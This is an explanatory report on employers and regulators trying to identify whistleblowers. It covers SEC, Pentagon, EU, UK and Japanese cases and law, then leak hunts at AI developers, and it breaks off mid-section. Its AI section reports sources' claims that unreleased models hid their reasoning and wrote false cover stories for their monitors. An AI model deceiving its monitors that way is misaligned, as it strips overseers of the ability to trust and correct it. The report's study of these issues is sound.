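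Peter Earle, a former Milstream trader, gave the SEC his handwritten notebooks in early 2010. In April 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that an SEC lawyer had shown one of the notebooks to an executive who used to supervise Earle. The executive recognized the handwriting and later told colleagues, "Pete's the whistleblower", according to Compliance Week. The executive had pages of familiar writing about trades, calls and meetings, much more than the two words on an envelope that West Suffolk's handwriting expert had struggled with.

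The Wall Street Journal called this an inadvertent breach. In a letter reproduced in Brown's *The SEC and Whitleblowers*, George Canellos, who ran the SEC's New York office, denied that it was inadvertent or a breach. He said the lawyer had discussed using the notebooks beforehand with a supervisor, who attended the interview. He also said that Earle's approach to the SEC was widely known among Pipeline and Milstream executives, and that because the lawyer had also used other traders' notes, Earle's notebook did not show who was cooperating.

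The argument about the other traders' notes depends on how the SEC got them. If Milstream had handed over notes from all six or so of its traders, Earle's would not have identified him as the whistleblower. But if the SEC could have obtained his notebook only from him, the notebook would have identified him however many others were on the table. Orrick's *And the Whistle Blows…* notes that it was unclear whether the company had also produced Earle's notes. The executive's remark suggests either that the other notes did not hide Earle's role or that the executive was repeating what he already believed.

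The two sides also disagree about when Earle lost his job. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the SEC that the whistleblower's firm had fired him after the exposure (Hamilton, 2012, *Sen. Grassley Seeks SEC Assurance on the Protection of Sensitive Whistleblower Information*). Canellos said Earle approached the SEC only after Milstream had dismissed him. If Canellos was right, Earle cannot have lost that job because of the notebook, although it could have made the next one harder to find.

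The SEC had promised Earle confidentiality, not anonymity, and it had a defensible reason to use his notes. They were important evidence, and a witness could confirm or dispute what they recorded. The SEC had less reason to show his handwriting, since its lawyer could have started with a typed extract and shown the original only if the witness challenged it. Grassley asked whether the SEC considered handwriting to be identifying information and trained its staff accordingly. It should do both, whether or not Pipeline already knew about Earle.

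In the dispute over Earle, a newspaper's account conflicts with that of the agency it criticized. The evidence is firmer in an earlier case. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that an SEC attorney had given JPMorgan's lawyer non-public information about a whistleblower at the bank. The First Amendment Coalition identifies the whistleblower as Peter Sivere, a compliance officer. POGO (2010) says the attorney encouraged the bank's lawyer to use the information against Sivere in a retaliation proceeding.

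Sivere was already in a dispute with the bank, so it knew his name. A promise of confidentiality should cover what a regulator knows about a reporter as well as the reporter's name, and it is hard to think of a good reason for a regulator to help an employer fight a retaliation claim.

### Thomas Drake and the Pentagon's watchdog

In September 2002, three former NSA officials and a congressional staff member complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about Trailblazer, an NSA surveillance program. Thomas Drake, then a senior NSA executive, supported the complaint. He asked the inspector general's office to keep his role anonymous, according to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016). But the office knew who he was, so it could offer him only confidentiality.

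In December 2005 the New York Times revealed a possibly illegal NSA surveillance program, and the FBI looked for the source. In July 2007 agents raided the homes of the four people who had filed the Trailblazer complaint, and in November they raided Drake's. According to Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration's War on Leaks* (2011), the FBI thought he might be a source for the article. His lawyer says he had nothing to do with the article.

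Prosecutors charged Drake in 2010 in a case involving a different newspaper, the Baltimore Sun. In 2011 they dropped ten felony counts, and he pleaded guilty to one count of exceeding his authorized use of a government computer.

In 2016, John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, alleged that his former colleagues had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department, which would explain how Drake became a suspect. He also alleged that they had withheld and perhaps destroyed evidence after the indictment and lied about it to a judge. Lynne Halbrooks, a former acting inspector general whom he accused, called his allegations false in Government Executive's *Fired Pentagon Whistleblower Goes Public in Attack on IG’s Office* (2016).

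In March 2016, the Office of Special Counsel told Crane there was a "substantial likelihood" that his information disclosed a possible violation of law, according to a letter quoted in Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Officials Now Under Justice Department Probe* (2016). The Nation, in an article by the journalist who first published Crane's story, overstated this as a substantial likelihood that his charges were true. The letter was grounds for an inquiry, which the Justice Department's inspector general then carried out.

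Officials have answered some of the questions in the case, but apparently not the one about Drake's name.

| Question | Official answer |
|---|---|
| Did Drake make legally protected disclosures to the Pentagon's auditors? | Yes, according to the Pentagon inspector general's office |
| Did NSA officials suspend him and move to dismiss him because of those disclosures? | No, according to the same office, because they didn't know about them |
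| Did the inspector general's office improperly destroy documents from the audit? | The Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence that it did |
| Did anyone in the office give Drake's name to the Justice Department? | No reported finding |

In 2018, the Office of Special Counsel accepted the Justice Department's findings about the documents and closed the case. It had some concerns about how the Pentagon office preserved documents but considered the findings reasonable. Crane accused the investigators of shielding misconduct, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018).

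The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation*, which comes from the office Crane accuses, gives another explanation of how Drake became a suspect. It says NSA security staff identified him while investigating leaks to the Baltimore Sun in 2006. Drake told the FBI that he had given a Sun reporter unclassified information, and that some of what he passed on might have been classified.

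Drake had not hidden his contact with the auditors either. They had a temporary office at NSA headquarters, and he told investigators that he had openly visited it about 12 times over 18 months, using his badge to get in. He believed the NSA knew about this contact. If so, the agency could have learned that he was helping the auditors even if no one at the Pentagon betrayed him.

However, the report doesn't disprove Crane's allegation. The office had an obvious interest in the answer, and it asked only whether the officials who took action against Drake knew about his disclosures. Those officials could have been unaware of the disclosures even if someone had given his name to the Justice Department. Both explanations could also be true, because the FBI could have received his name from the Pentagon while the NSA reached him through the Sun articles.

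If someone did pass on his name, helping to find a leaker would be a poor excuse. Everyone who complains about a secret program through the official channel knows about the program and dislikes it, so leak investigators will naturally be interested in them. A watchdog that shares their names gives investigators a list of suspects made up of people who tried to follow the rules.

Crane, who ran the whistleblower program, also says that his own office searched for whistleblowers. In Democracy Now!'s *Pentagon Whistleblower’s Disclosures Put a Lie to Obama, Clinton Claims About Snowden*, he alleges that Halbrooks asked him to name staff who had taken concerns about the office to Congress, because she feared they would hurt her chances of becoming the permanent inspector general. He lost his job in February 2013.

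## Penalties for trying to identify a reporter, and effects on later reporting

A watchdog or compliance officer who passes on a reporter's name usually breaks a duty of confidentiality. Most whistleblowing laws punish employers for revealing a reporter's name or retaliating, but only some also punish them for trying to identify the reporter. An employer that tries and fails, as Barclays did, may therefore not break any whistleblowing law.

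| Where | Is it unlawful to search and find nobody? | Penalty for the search itself |
|---|---|---|
| United States (securities law) | Yes, if the search impedes contact with the regulator | Civil penalty |
| European Union | No express ban, but it may count as attempted retaliation | Depends on the member state |
| United Kingdom | No express ban, but a bank executive may breach a general duty of care | A fine in finance, usually none elsewhere |
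| Japan | Yes, without a justifiable reason | None |

### HomeStreet and Rule 21F-17

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids any action to impede someone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The rule gives the example of threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It doesn't mention searches for whistleblowers, but in January 2017 the SEC applied it to a company that had searched for one.

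The company was HomeStreet, a financial firm in Seattle, and the case began with its accounting for about 20 fixed-rate commercial loans. Such loans lose value when interest rates rise, so HomeStreet had entered into swaps to offset the losses. It chose an accounting treatment that steadies reported income by setting gains on the swaps against losses on the loans. A company may use this treatment only while regular tests show that these gains and losses offset each other closely enough. According to the SEC's *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017), treasurer Darrell van Amen made sure that some of the tests between 2011 and 2014 included unsupported adjustments so that HomeStreet could keep using the treatment.

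Employees reported the errors to management, and the company concluded that the adjustments were incorrect. In April 2015 the SEC asked HomeStreet for documents about its hedge accounting. Presuming that a whistleblower had complained, the company tried to find out who it was. One person under suspicion heard that HomeStreet might be able to refuse to pay his legal costs during the SEC's investigation.

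SEC Actions' *SEC Settles Another Action Involving Whistleblowers* identifies this person as a former executive who had already denied being the whistleblower. Before paying his legal bill, HomeStreet asked him again through his lawyer, who cited Rule 21F-17. The company also required departing employees to give up any SEC whistleblower award or risk losing their severance pay.

HomeStreet agreed to pay $500,000 and van Amen $20,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The company also promised to make reasonable efforts to find the former employees who had signed the waiver and tell them that it no longer applied.

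The rule forbids impeding people from talking to the SEC, so the SEC did not need to show that HomeStreet had identified a whistleblower. When someone is waiting for the company to pay a lawyer, being asked "Are you the whistleblower?" can discourage him from talking to the SEC, even if he has never done so. Other employees who hear about it may also keep quiet. If the rule required a successful identification, a company could frighten its whole staff and avoid a penalty as long as it failed to find the whistleblower.

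HomeStreet said it had searched for the whistleblower to understand the nature of the investigation, according to Governance Intelligence's *SEC has been actively enforcing whistleblower protection rules*. This is a weak excuse because the SEC had told the company which documents it wanted, and its own employees had already explained what was wrong with the tests. Jina Choi, who ran the SEC's San Francisco office, said that companies that focus on finding a whistleblower instead of checking for illegal conduct "are severely missing the point".

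The case leaves doubt about whether a search alone breaks the rule. The SEC listed the search together with the hint about legal costs and the severance waivers, either of which might have broken the rule on its own. The SEC also didn't say how much of the $500,000 was for impeding whistleblowers, and the order, as NYU Law quotes it, describes the matter as one about books, records and accounting controls. Because HomeStreet settled, no court considered whether checking an access log, without questions or threats, would "impede" someone who didn't know about it.

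The rule also protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It wouldn't help a nurse who writes to a patient's family, or an engineer who sends a newspaper evidence of a danger unrelated to investors.

### The European directive and a failed search

The EU's whistleblower directive forbids disclosing a reporter's identity to anyone except the staff authorized to handle reports, unless the reporter consents or the law requires disclosure in an official investigation or court case. Member states must penalize people who break this rule, retaliate against reporters, bring vexatious lawsuits against them, or hinder or try to hinder reporting. The directive does not expressly forbid an employer to look for a reporter.

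A search that fails to identify the reporter may still breach confidentiality, since the duty also covers clues to the reporter's identity. Suppose a compliance officer gives the security team an anonymous letter and its envelope, and the team never works out who sent them. If the team was not authorized to handle the report and the envelope could have identified the sender, the officer probably breached confidentiality by handing them over. If the team had started from a letter published in a newspaper and searched only its own logs, nobody would have passed on anything confidential.

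A reporter's lawyer could also argue that the search is itself retaliation. The directive's definition of retaliation includes acts prompted by a report that "may cause" the reporter unjustified harm, and it also bans threats and attempts. An executive who searches for a critic to dismiss them fits this description quite well, even if the search fails. The argument is much weaker if the employer can plausibly say it only wanted to ask the reporter some questions.

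The ban on hindering reports is harder to apply, since the employer can argue that it had already received the report. But a reporter who has written to the employer may be planning to go to a regulator next, and a search could stop them. Whether these arguments succeed depends on national law, because each member state defines its own offenses and fines. The directive sets only a minimum, so a state can ban searches outright.

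### What British law leaves out

Britain's main whistleblowing law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, gives workers a right to compensation if their employer dismisses or otherwise harms them because they made a protected disclosure. It doesn't forbid employers from trying to identify who made a disclosure, and it imposes no general duty to keep that person's name secret.

The worker has to enforce the law by bringing a claim to an employment tribunal. A reporter whose employer tried and failed to identify them would have to give up their anonymity to do this.

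People whom the employer wrongly suspects face a different difficulty, because the law protects workers who have made a disclosure and they haven't made the one in question. At West Suffolk Hospital, the four suspects who had openly raised concerns about the anesthetist might have argued that the hospital suspected them because of those concerns. The other three would have needed another ground for a claim, such as breach of contract or misuse of their personal data.

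Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, requires banks and large insurers to be able to handle anonymous and confidential concerns, and to take reasonable measures to prevent anyone under their control from victimizing a whistleblower. But the FCA has no rule that explicitly bans firms from trying to identify a reporter. It fined Barclays' chief executive for breaking a general duty to act with skill, care and diligence.

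An executive breaches that duty by being careless, so a more careful one might escape punishment. If an executive obtained a written ruling from Compliance that a letter was false and malicious, left the search to others and kept good notes, the regulator would find it much harder to show a lack of care, but the letter's writer would be in just as much danger. These financial rules also don't apply to hospitals or software companies.

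### Japan's ban on searching

Since 1 December 2026, Japan has banned employers from trying to identify a whistleblower "without justifiable grounds". Under Article 11-3 of the *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004, as amended in 2025), the ban covers demanding to know who the whistleblower is and "any other act for the purpose of identifying a whistleblower" (English reference translation by Japanese Law Translation). *Key Upcoming Changes to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act* (Abe, Johns and Fukazawa, 2025) describes this as a ban on "whistleblower hunting".

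An employer therefore breaks the law by starting a search for that purpose, whether or not the search succeeds. Staley never learned who wrote the John Q. Public letter, but his instruction to trace it would have been the kind of act the article describes.

The ban applies to employers of every size, including government bodies. It protects employees, agency workers, freelancers and company officers, as well as former employees and freelancers who left within the past year. It also covers reports made before it took effect, so an employer can't resume searching for someone who made a report in 2025.

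The Consumer Affairs Agency notes in its handbook on the amended law that the ban protects some people whom the law doesn't protect from dismissal. A worker who goes to the press is protected from retaliation only if he or she has reasonable grounds to believe the report and meets a further condition, such as a well-founded fear that the employer would destroy evidence. The employer must not search for that worker even if he or she meets neither requirement. This is sensible because the employer usually can't judge what an unknown person had reason to believe.

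But the ban covers only whistleblowing as the Act defines it. The report must concern conduct that is a crime or can lead to a penalty under one of 509 listed laws (as of June 2026). An anonymous letter that accuses a director of incompetence or favoritism would often fall outside the ban.

A report made for a "wrongful purpose" is also unprotected, so an accused manager could try to justify a search for the reporter by alleging a bad motive, as executives have done elsewhere. The handbook interprets this exception narrowly, applying it only to people who seek an improper gain or want to do unjustified damage. A reporter may dislike the employer, or hope to gain an advantage in a negotiation, without having a wrongful purpose. An employer that starts a search because a letter sounds spiteful is therefore taking a risk.

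### What counts as a justifiable reason

The Consumer Affairs Agency (消費者庁), which administers the Act, gives one example of a justifiable reason to seek a reporter's identity. The example appears in both its draft commentary, *公益通報者保護法に基づく指針（令和３年内閣府告示第 118 号）の解説（案）* (2026), and the handbook, which calls the permitted cases very limited.

In one example, an employer receives an anonymous report and can't investigate or correct the problem without knowing how the reporter noticed it. A designated handler, who is legally bound to secrecy, may then ask the reporter questions whose answers could identify them. If the report says that staff at an unnamed factory falsify inspection results, the handler could ask which factory and which shift.

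The example covers only a trained handler who asks the reporter directly, and the reporter can refuse to answer. It does not justify a security team searching print logs or an accused manager trying to find out whom to blame. The commentary offers it only as an illustration, so other reasons may be justifiable, but an employer relying on one would be guessing that it qualifies.

Employers can often get the information they need without trying to identify the reporter. The agency's commentary says they must accept anonymous reports, and it suggests an email address that doesn't identify the reporter, a chat system, or an outside hotline that withholds the name. To keep colleagues from realizing that a report prompted an investigation, it suggests presenting the investigation as a surprise audit, combining it with a routine one, beginning with side issues, or running dummy inquiries in other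 departments. If inspectors ask all six factories for their test records, staff at the factory in the report have less reason to wonder which of them complained. Dummy inquiries require an employer to mislead its own staff, which is uncomfortable advice in a document about trust, but their purpose is to protect the reporter.

### A ban without a penalty

The amended Act has several criminal penalties, but none for breaking the search ban.

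| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Searching for a reporter | None |
| A designated handler revealing information that identifies one | Fine of ¥300,000 |
| Dismissing or disciplining a worker for reporting | Six months in prison or a fine of ¥300,000 for the person responsible, and a fine of ¥30 million for the company |

If a manager persuades a handler to name the reporter, prosecutors could charge him with inciting the handler's breach of secrecy. If he instead works out the name from an access log, he avoids that charge and faces prosecution only if he or his colleagues then punish the reporter.

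The agency can act indirectly against companies. Employers with more than 300 workers must have a system that prevents searches for a reporter's identity, and the official guidelines require them to discipline staff who carry one out. They must also tell their workers how they prevent these searches (Baker McKenzie, 2026). If an employer neglects these duties, the agency can recommend changes and publish the company's name if it doesn't comply. The agency can't order it to comply, though it can do so when a company fails to appoint handlers.

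This leaves much of the discipline to the employer, which is a problem if the chief executive tried to identify the reporter. His subordinates are unlikely to dismiss him, though a board might.

The Act also exempts national and local government from the agency's recommendations and from the ¥30 million fine. If a governor did today what the governor of Hyogo did in 2024, the search ban would still apply to the prefecture, and individual officials could be prosecuted if they disciplined the author for whistleblowing. The panel that called the Hyogo search illegal had to rely on the earlier law, whose guidelines already required employers to take measures against searches. The new article makes the same conclusion easier to reach but does not add a punishment.

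A reporter in Japan can sue or use mediation, and a written ban should help. But as in Britain, either step could expose a reporter who is still anonymous, so the ban will probably be most useful to people whose employers have already identified them.

### Objections from business, and the replies

In *公益通報者保護法の改正議論に関する意見* (2018), Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, complained that the debate over an earlier round of reform was too punitive. It said that companies were already improving their systems voluntarily and that more than 90% of the members who answered its survey had an internal hotline. Keidanren was writing years before the search ban, but its argument applies to any new restriction on employers.

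A hotline does little good if workers don't know about it or don't trust it. In a government survey published in early 2024, only 45.6% of workers at employers with more than 300 staff knew that their employer had one.

A more specific worry was that the ban might make ordinary investigations illegal. Someone who looks into a report of falsified tests has to interview the people who ran them, one of whom may be the reporter. The drafters therefore defined a search by its purpose, so interviewing staff, sending questionnaires and reading documents to establish whether the allegation is true doesn't count as a search for the reporter.

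An investigator who checks the access log for a safety report may want to find out which managers knew of the danger, or may be looking for the whistleblower. The investigator's next step is often the best evidence of which it is. Someone investigating the managers will compare the log with the decisions they made, while someone looking for the whistleblower will compare it with the date of the newspaper article and may keep searching after the allegation has proved true. An employer can protect honest investigators by writing down beforehand what question each search is meant to answer.

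Employers also complain about workers who use reports to win better treatment or to get rid of a colleague they dislike. These reports can take up time hotlines need for serious cases. But handlers can set aside a baseless complaint without knowing who wrote it, and Japanese criminal law already covers many deliberate falsehoods, such as defamation or obstruction of business. The police can investigate serious crimes of this kind, and they have no personal interest in silencing the writer.

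The sharpest disagreement was over whether to punish attempts to identify a reporter. The government committee that reviewed the law considered a criminal penalty and decided against one for the time being. It doubted that a search without retaliation was bad enough to be a crime, and it feared that investigators would become too nervous to ask legitimate questions. It also thought a penalty for searching would be out of balance with the rest of the law, which doesn't punish a supervisor who receives a report and reveals the reporter's name, unless the supervisor is a designated handler. A search is often only preparation for retaliation, and Japan punishes preparation mainly for grave crimes such as murder and robbery. The committee also found no ban on searches, or penalty for them, in the whistleblower laws of the major advanced countries.

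The concern about nervous investigators is reasonable, especially when the difference between a lawful and an unlawful act is intent. But it is an argument against prosecuting individuals, not against fining companies. An administrative fine on an employer that let an accused executive direct a search would not penalize the junior investigator. The claim that a search does little harm by itself is less convincing. The committee accepted that a search frightens the reporter and discourages other workers from speaking, and both can happen even if nobody is identified.

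### Whether searches silence other reporters

Regulators treat it as obvious that searches deter reporting. It is a reasonable belief, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

The Japanese survey asked roughly 10,000 workers to imagine that they had seen a serious breach of the law at work. Of those who said they would report it to their employer first, 62.6% wanted to do so anonymously. Of those who wanted anonymity, 57.4% said it was because giving their name might lead to unfavorable treatment. So about 36% of those who would report to their employer first wanted anonymity for fear of retaliation.

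The respondents said they value anonymity, but not that they would stay silent without it. Some might report under their own names, and others might go to a regulator or a journalist. Answers about a hypothetical breach also poorly predict what people do about a real one, when they may be accusing a friend or risking the income that pays their mortgage.

In the same survey, 48.9% of those who would go outside the company first gave as a reason that they didn't expect their employer to respond properly, and 36.6% cited fear of unfavorable treatment. A search for the reporter could add to both concerns, because it suggests that managers care more about who complained than about the complaint itself.

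Another of the survey's findings looks like stronger evidence than it is.

| | Know the reporting system well | Don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Would report a serious breach | 53.7% | 9.2% |
| Have actually reported something at work | 18.3% | 1.8% |

Workers who knew the system well were ten times as likely to have made a report. Training may have encouraged them to report, and three-quarters of them said they had learned about the system through training or information at work. But some people must have learned about it because they needed to report something, and employers that train their staff well may also treat reporters better. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't cover what happens after an organization tries to identify a reporter.

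The most direct way to test whether an attempt to identify a reporter affects later reporting would be to count reports before and after staff learn of the attempt. The regulators in the Barclays case required figures that might have helped, but none from before 2017. The search for the reporter took place in the summer of 2016, so the figures don't include a year before the search for comparison.

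The evidence from West Suffolk has a similar gap. Inspectors found a fear of speaking up there after the search, which fits the theory, but the fear may have begun earlier, when executives overruled the doctors who objected to the anesthetist's return to work. Without an earlier measurement, nobody can say how much the demand for fingerprints added to it.

Even with good records, a single workplace usually has too few reports to show whether a search for a reporter changed later reporting. Suppose a hospital receives 40 reports in the year before a search and 30 in the year after. If each of the 70 reports had been equally likely to fall in either year, a gap of ten or more would occur more than a quarter of the time. If reports at a bank fell from 400 to 300, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the bank might also have cut its staff, closed a troubled division or become more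 honest.

The number of hotline reports can also change for reasons other than deterrence. It may rise because news of a search reminds people that the hotline exists, or because a new chief executive promises to listen. It may fall because reporters go elsewhere. If internal reports drop from 100 to 80 while reports to the regulator rise from 5 to 25, total reporting has not fallen, but the employer hears about fewer of its own problems. Someone who looks only at the hotline could mistake the 20% fall for deterrence.

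Comparing the bank with similar organizations would address some of these difficulties. If reports fell by 20% at the bank that searched for the reporter and rose by 10% at its competitors, the bank would have about 27% fewer reports than it might otherwise have had. That would be fairly persuasive if several banks showed the same pattern and researchers could also count reports to regulators.

A failed search might reassure people. Barclays used its own security staff and a postal inspector but couldn't find the letter's author, so an employee who read about the case could reasonably conclude that an anonymous letter is quite safe. But the employee would also learn that the chief executive was willing to look for the author and kept his job afterward. A count of reports can't show which of these lessons people believe.

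The effect of Japan's new ban will also be hard to isolate. The same amendment introduced criminal penalties for dismissing a reporter, and it made courts presume that a dismissal or disciplinary action within a year of a report is retaliation. If Japanese workers report more in 2027, any of these changes could be the cause. Comparing large employers with small ones wouldn't help, because the ban applies to both.

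## Leak hunts at AI developers and what they promise reporters

Japan now explicitly bans searching for a whistleblower, but no law does so in California, where the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters. Staff at these companies, which train advanced AI models, may learn that a model is dangerous months before anyone outside sees it. They also handle secrets that competitors and foreign governments would like to have, so developers have a real reason to investigate leaks.

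### Two dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo relied on one person with knowledge of the situation and could not say what the two men had allegedly leaked. According to Silicon UK, OpenAI fired them after an internal investigation.

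Aschenbrenner worked on a team that studied how to keep very capable AI systems safe. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined a failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman the previous November. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarizes the account Aschenbrenner gave in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo about OpenAI's security and taken his concerns to the board, and human resources then gave him a formal warning. He said OpenAI later told him that raising those concerns was a reason for his dismissal. The company also accused him of sharing a document with sensitive information, but he denied that it was sensitive. He said OpenAI had also questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company."

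OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo, according to Digital Trends.

Aschenbrenner's memo raised the safety concern that the intelligence services of countries such as China might be able to get into OpenAI's systems. He hadn't hidden that he wrote it, so OpenAI didn't need to unmask him. The leak allegation concerned a different document. If his account is right, the company used a leak investigation to get rid of a known whistleblower.

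Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have found a real breach of its rules and punished it more harshly because the memo had annoyed people. To judge that, an outsider would need to know whether the investigation began before or after the memo reached the board, and what happened to colleagues who had shared similar documents. It isn't clear whether any safety concern played a part in Izmailov's dismissal.

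### Meta and xAI

In January 2025 a Meta executive warned staff that they could lose their jobs for leaking, and someone quickly leaked the warning, Fortune (2025) reported. On 8 February Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, told employees that Meta was close to identifying the leakers, according to TheCable. Meta had fired about 20 people by 27 February.

*Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025) reports that memos and recordings of internal meetings had reached the press. eNCA's *Meta fires employees for leaks amid Zuckerberg's Trump pivot* connects the timing of the firings with criticism of chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's turn toward President Trump. Neither article mentions a safety concern, and Meta did not explain how it had identified the 20 employees.

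Meta reminds employees that leaking internal information is against its policies "no matter the intent", and it said it expected to fire more people. Under a rule like this, nobody at Meta has to guess an unknown leaker's motives, which executives elsewhere have done badly. But an engineer who gave a journalist evidence that a model could help build a weapon would break the same rule as someone who passed on gossip from a staff meeting. The law may treat the two differently, but an employee who read only Meta's statement would not know that.

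The leak at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did involve a complaint. In July 2025, anonymous insiders gave Business Insider documents and Slack messages about "Project Skippy", in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to teach the chatbot Grok to recognize emotions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), the insiders worried about misuse of their likenesses, a concern about workplace privacy rather than a dangerous model. If they were among the employees asked to take part, the invitation list narrowed the candidates to a little over 200, and identifying one person out of 200 takes less than 8 bits of information.

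### OpenAI's leak-search tool

OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of news stories, according to Palazzolo's *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT* (The Information, February 2026). The report relies on one unnamed person's account.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* reports that when an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team pastes the text into a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The tool finds the files and channels that contain the published information, then lists the people who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

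The Decoder notes that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that searches Slack, Google Docs and other company records to help staff analyze data. The agent makes the account more plausible, since security staff would need little more than the tool their colleagues already had, but its existence does not confirm that they use it to find leakers.

Suppose an article contains three facts that the tool finds in three places.

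| Fact in the article | Where the tool finds it | People with access |
|---|---|---|
| A launch has moved to May | Slack channel | 400 |
| The model failed a safety test | Document | 60 |
| An executive wanted to launch anyway | Email thread | 12 |

If five people had access to all three files, and a single source supplied everything from them, the source is one of the five. But journalists like to have more than one source. If one person told the reporter about the test and another about the executive, it may well be that neither had access to all three files and that all five people are innocent.

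As with access logs, the same innocent people may match article after article, especially an executive's assistant or a senior safety researcher, who can open far more files than most employees. Being able to open a file is also weaker evidence of leaking than having opened it.

The tool's main advantage over an ordinary search is that its language model can match meanings as well as words. A keyword search for "failed a safety test" would miss a Slack message that reads "evals came back red, pushing to May". Retyping or paraphrasing a leaked document removes most identifying marks, but it offers little protection against a search for the information itself.

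A search of this kind also takes little work. Pasting in an article takes a minute, whereas the contractor's staff at the FDA had to review tens of thousands of screenshots by hand. A security team that used to choose which leaks to pursue can now look into every story. The reported procedure doesn't require anyone to decide first whether the article reveals a danger.

### The developers' case

A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. An AI developer therefore has more to lose from a single theft than most companies do.

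OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It says current and former employees may not reveal its secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, because its technology matters to US national security. Aschenbrenner's memo supports part of this argument, because he too thought foreign spies were a serious threat.

An OpenAI engineer was arrested in October 2026, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. The reported accusation does not involve a safety concern.

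If the accusation is true, OpenAI could hardly have ignored the device. The case supports investigating suspected spying, but a company can do that without trying to identify someone who complained about a safety test. However, a leak investigation may start before anyone knows whether it will find a spy or a whistleblower.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, also counts unauthorized copying of model weights as a "critical safety incident" if it results in injury, death or loss of property. Developers must report such incidents to the state, so they need to be able to investigate them.

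OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have also lobbied against bills that included whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues that lawmakers can design the protections to avoid this. SB 53 is a reasonable example because it lets employees take their evidence to the state's attorney general, exempts their reports from public-records requests, and requires the attorney general to leave trade secrets out of any published summary. The argument about trade secrets is stronger against disclosures to the press, which SB 53 does not explicitly protect.

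### "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 OpenAI drew criticism for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, or lose equity they had already earned. It has since dropped the policy. The following month thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously.

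According to Whistleblower Network News, the letter's signatories asked developers to stop using non-disparagement agreements, provide an anonymous channel for concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public. They wanted the channel to reach the board, regulators and suitable outside bodies, and to be open to former employees.

The letter asked for a "verifiably" anonymous process. People who use an ordinary hotline have to trust the company's promise that it can't see who sent a message. A verifiable process would let them, or an expert acting for them, check this. For example, an outside organization could run the channel, let people reach it from personal devices, and have independent auditors confirm that it keeps no record of their internet addresses, so the company would have no log to consult if it later decided to identify them.

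Even that would protect only the channel a report is sent through, and the contents could still identify the person who sent it. The letter's request for a route to regulators is therefore at least as important, because a regulator can check a complaint without showing the developer the text.

### The employees who spoke to Axios

More than two dozen people spoke anonymously for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November. They were familiar with debates inside the two companies, but some may not have worked there. They said that unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted developers to stop training new models.

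Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. An employee who believes this has little reason to use an internal channel that leads to the same executives.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work still lay ahead. The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

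The sources who work at the companies are whistleblowers in the ordinary sense, since they described a danger, but their legal position is weaker. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. An employee who told the attorney general the same things might well be protected.

That could depend on whether a model's deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can be a critical safety incident if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in such a test. An engineer who saw the deception in ordinary use, and had good reason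 to think the company had not reported it in time, could report a breach of the law. If it happened in such a test, the engineer would need another basis for the complaint.

The number of sources gives each of them some protection. A company that searched for one person with access to everything in the article would probably fail, because no single source needs to have known it all. But finding and dismissing one source could be enough to frighten the rest.

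### Four questions about reporting policies

An employee deciding whether to report anonymously should want to know what the company may do to identify them. Barclays had good written procedures, but its chief executive still ordered a search for an anonymous whistleblower. The questions in the table are based on how such searches have gone wrong.

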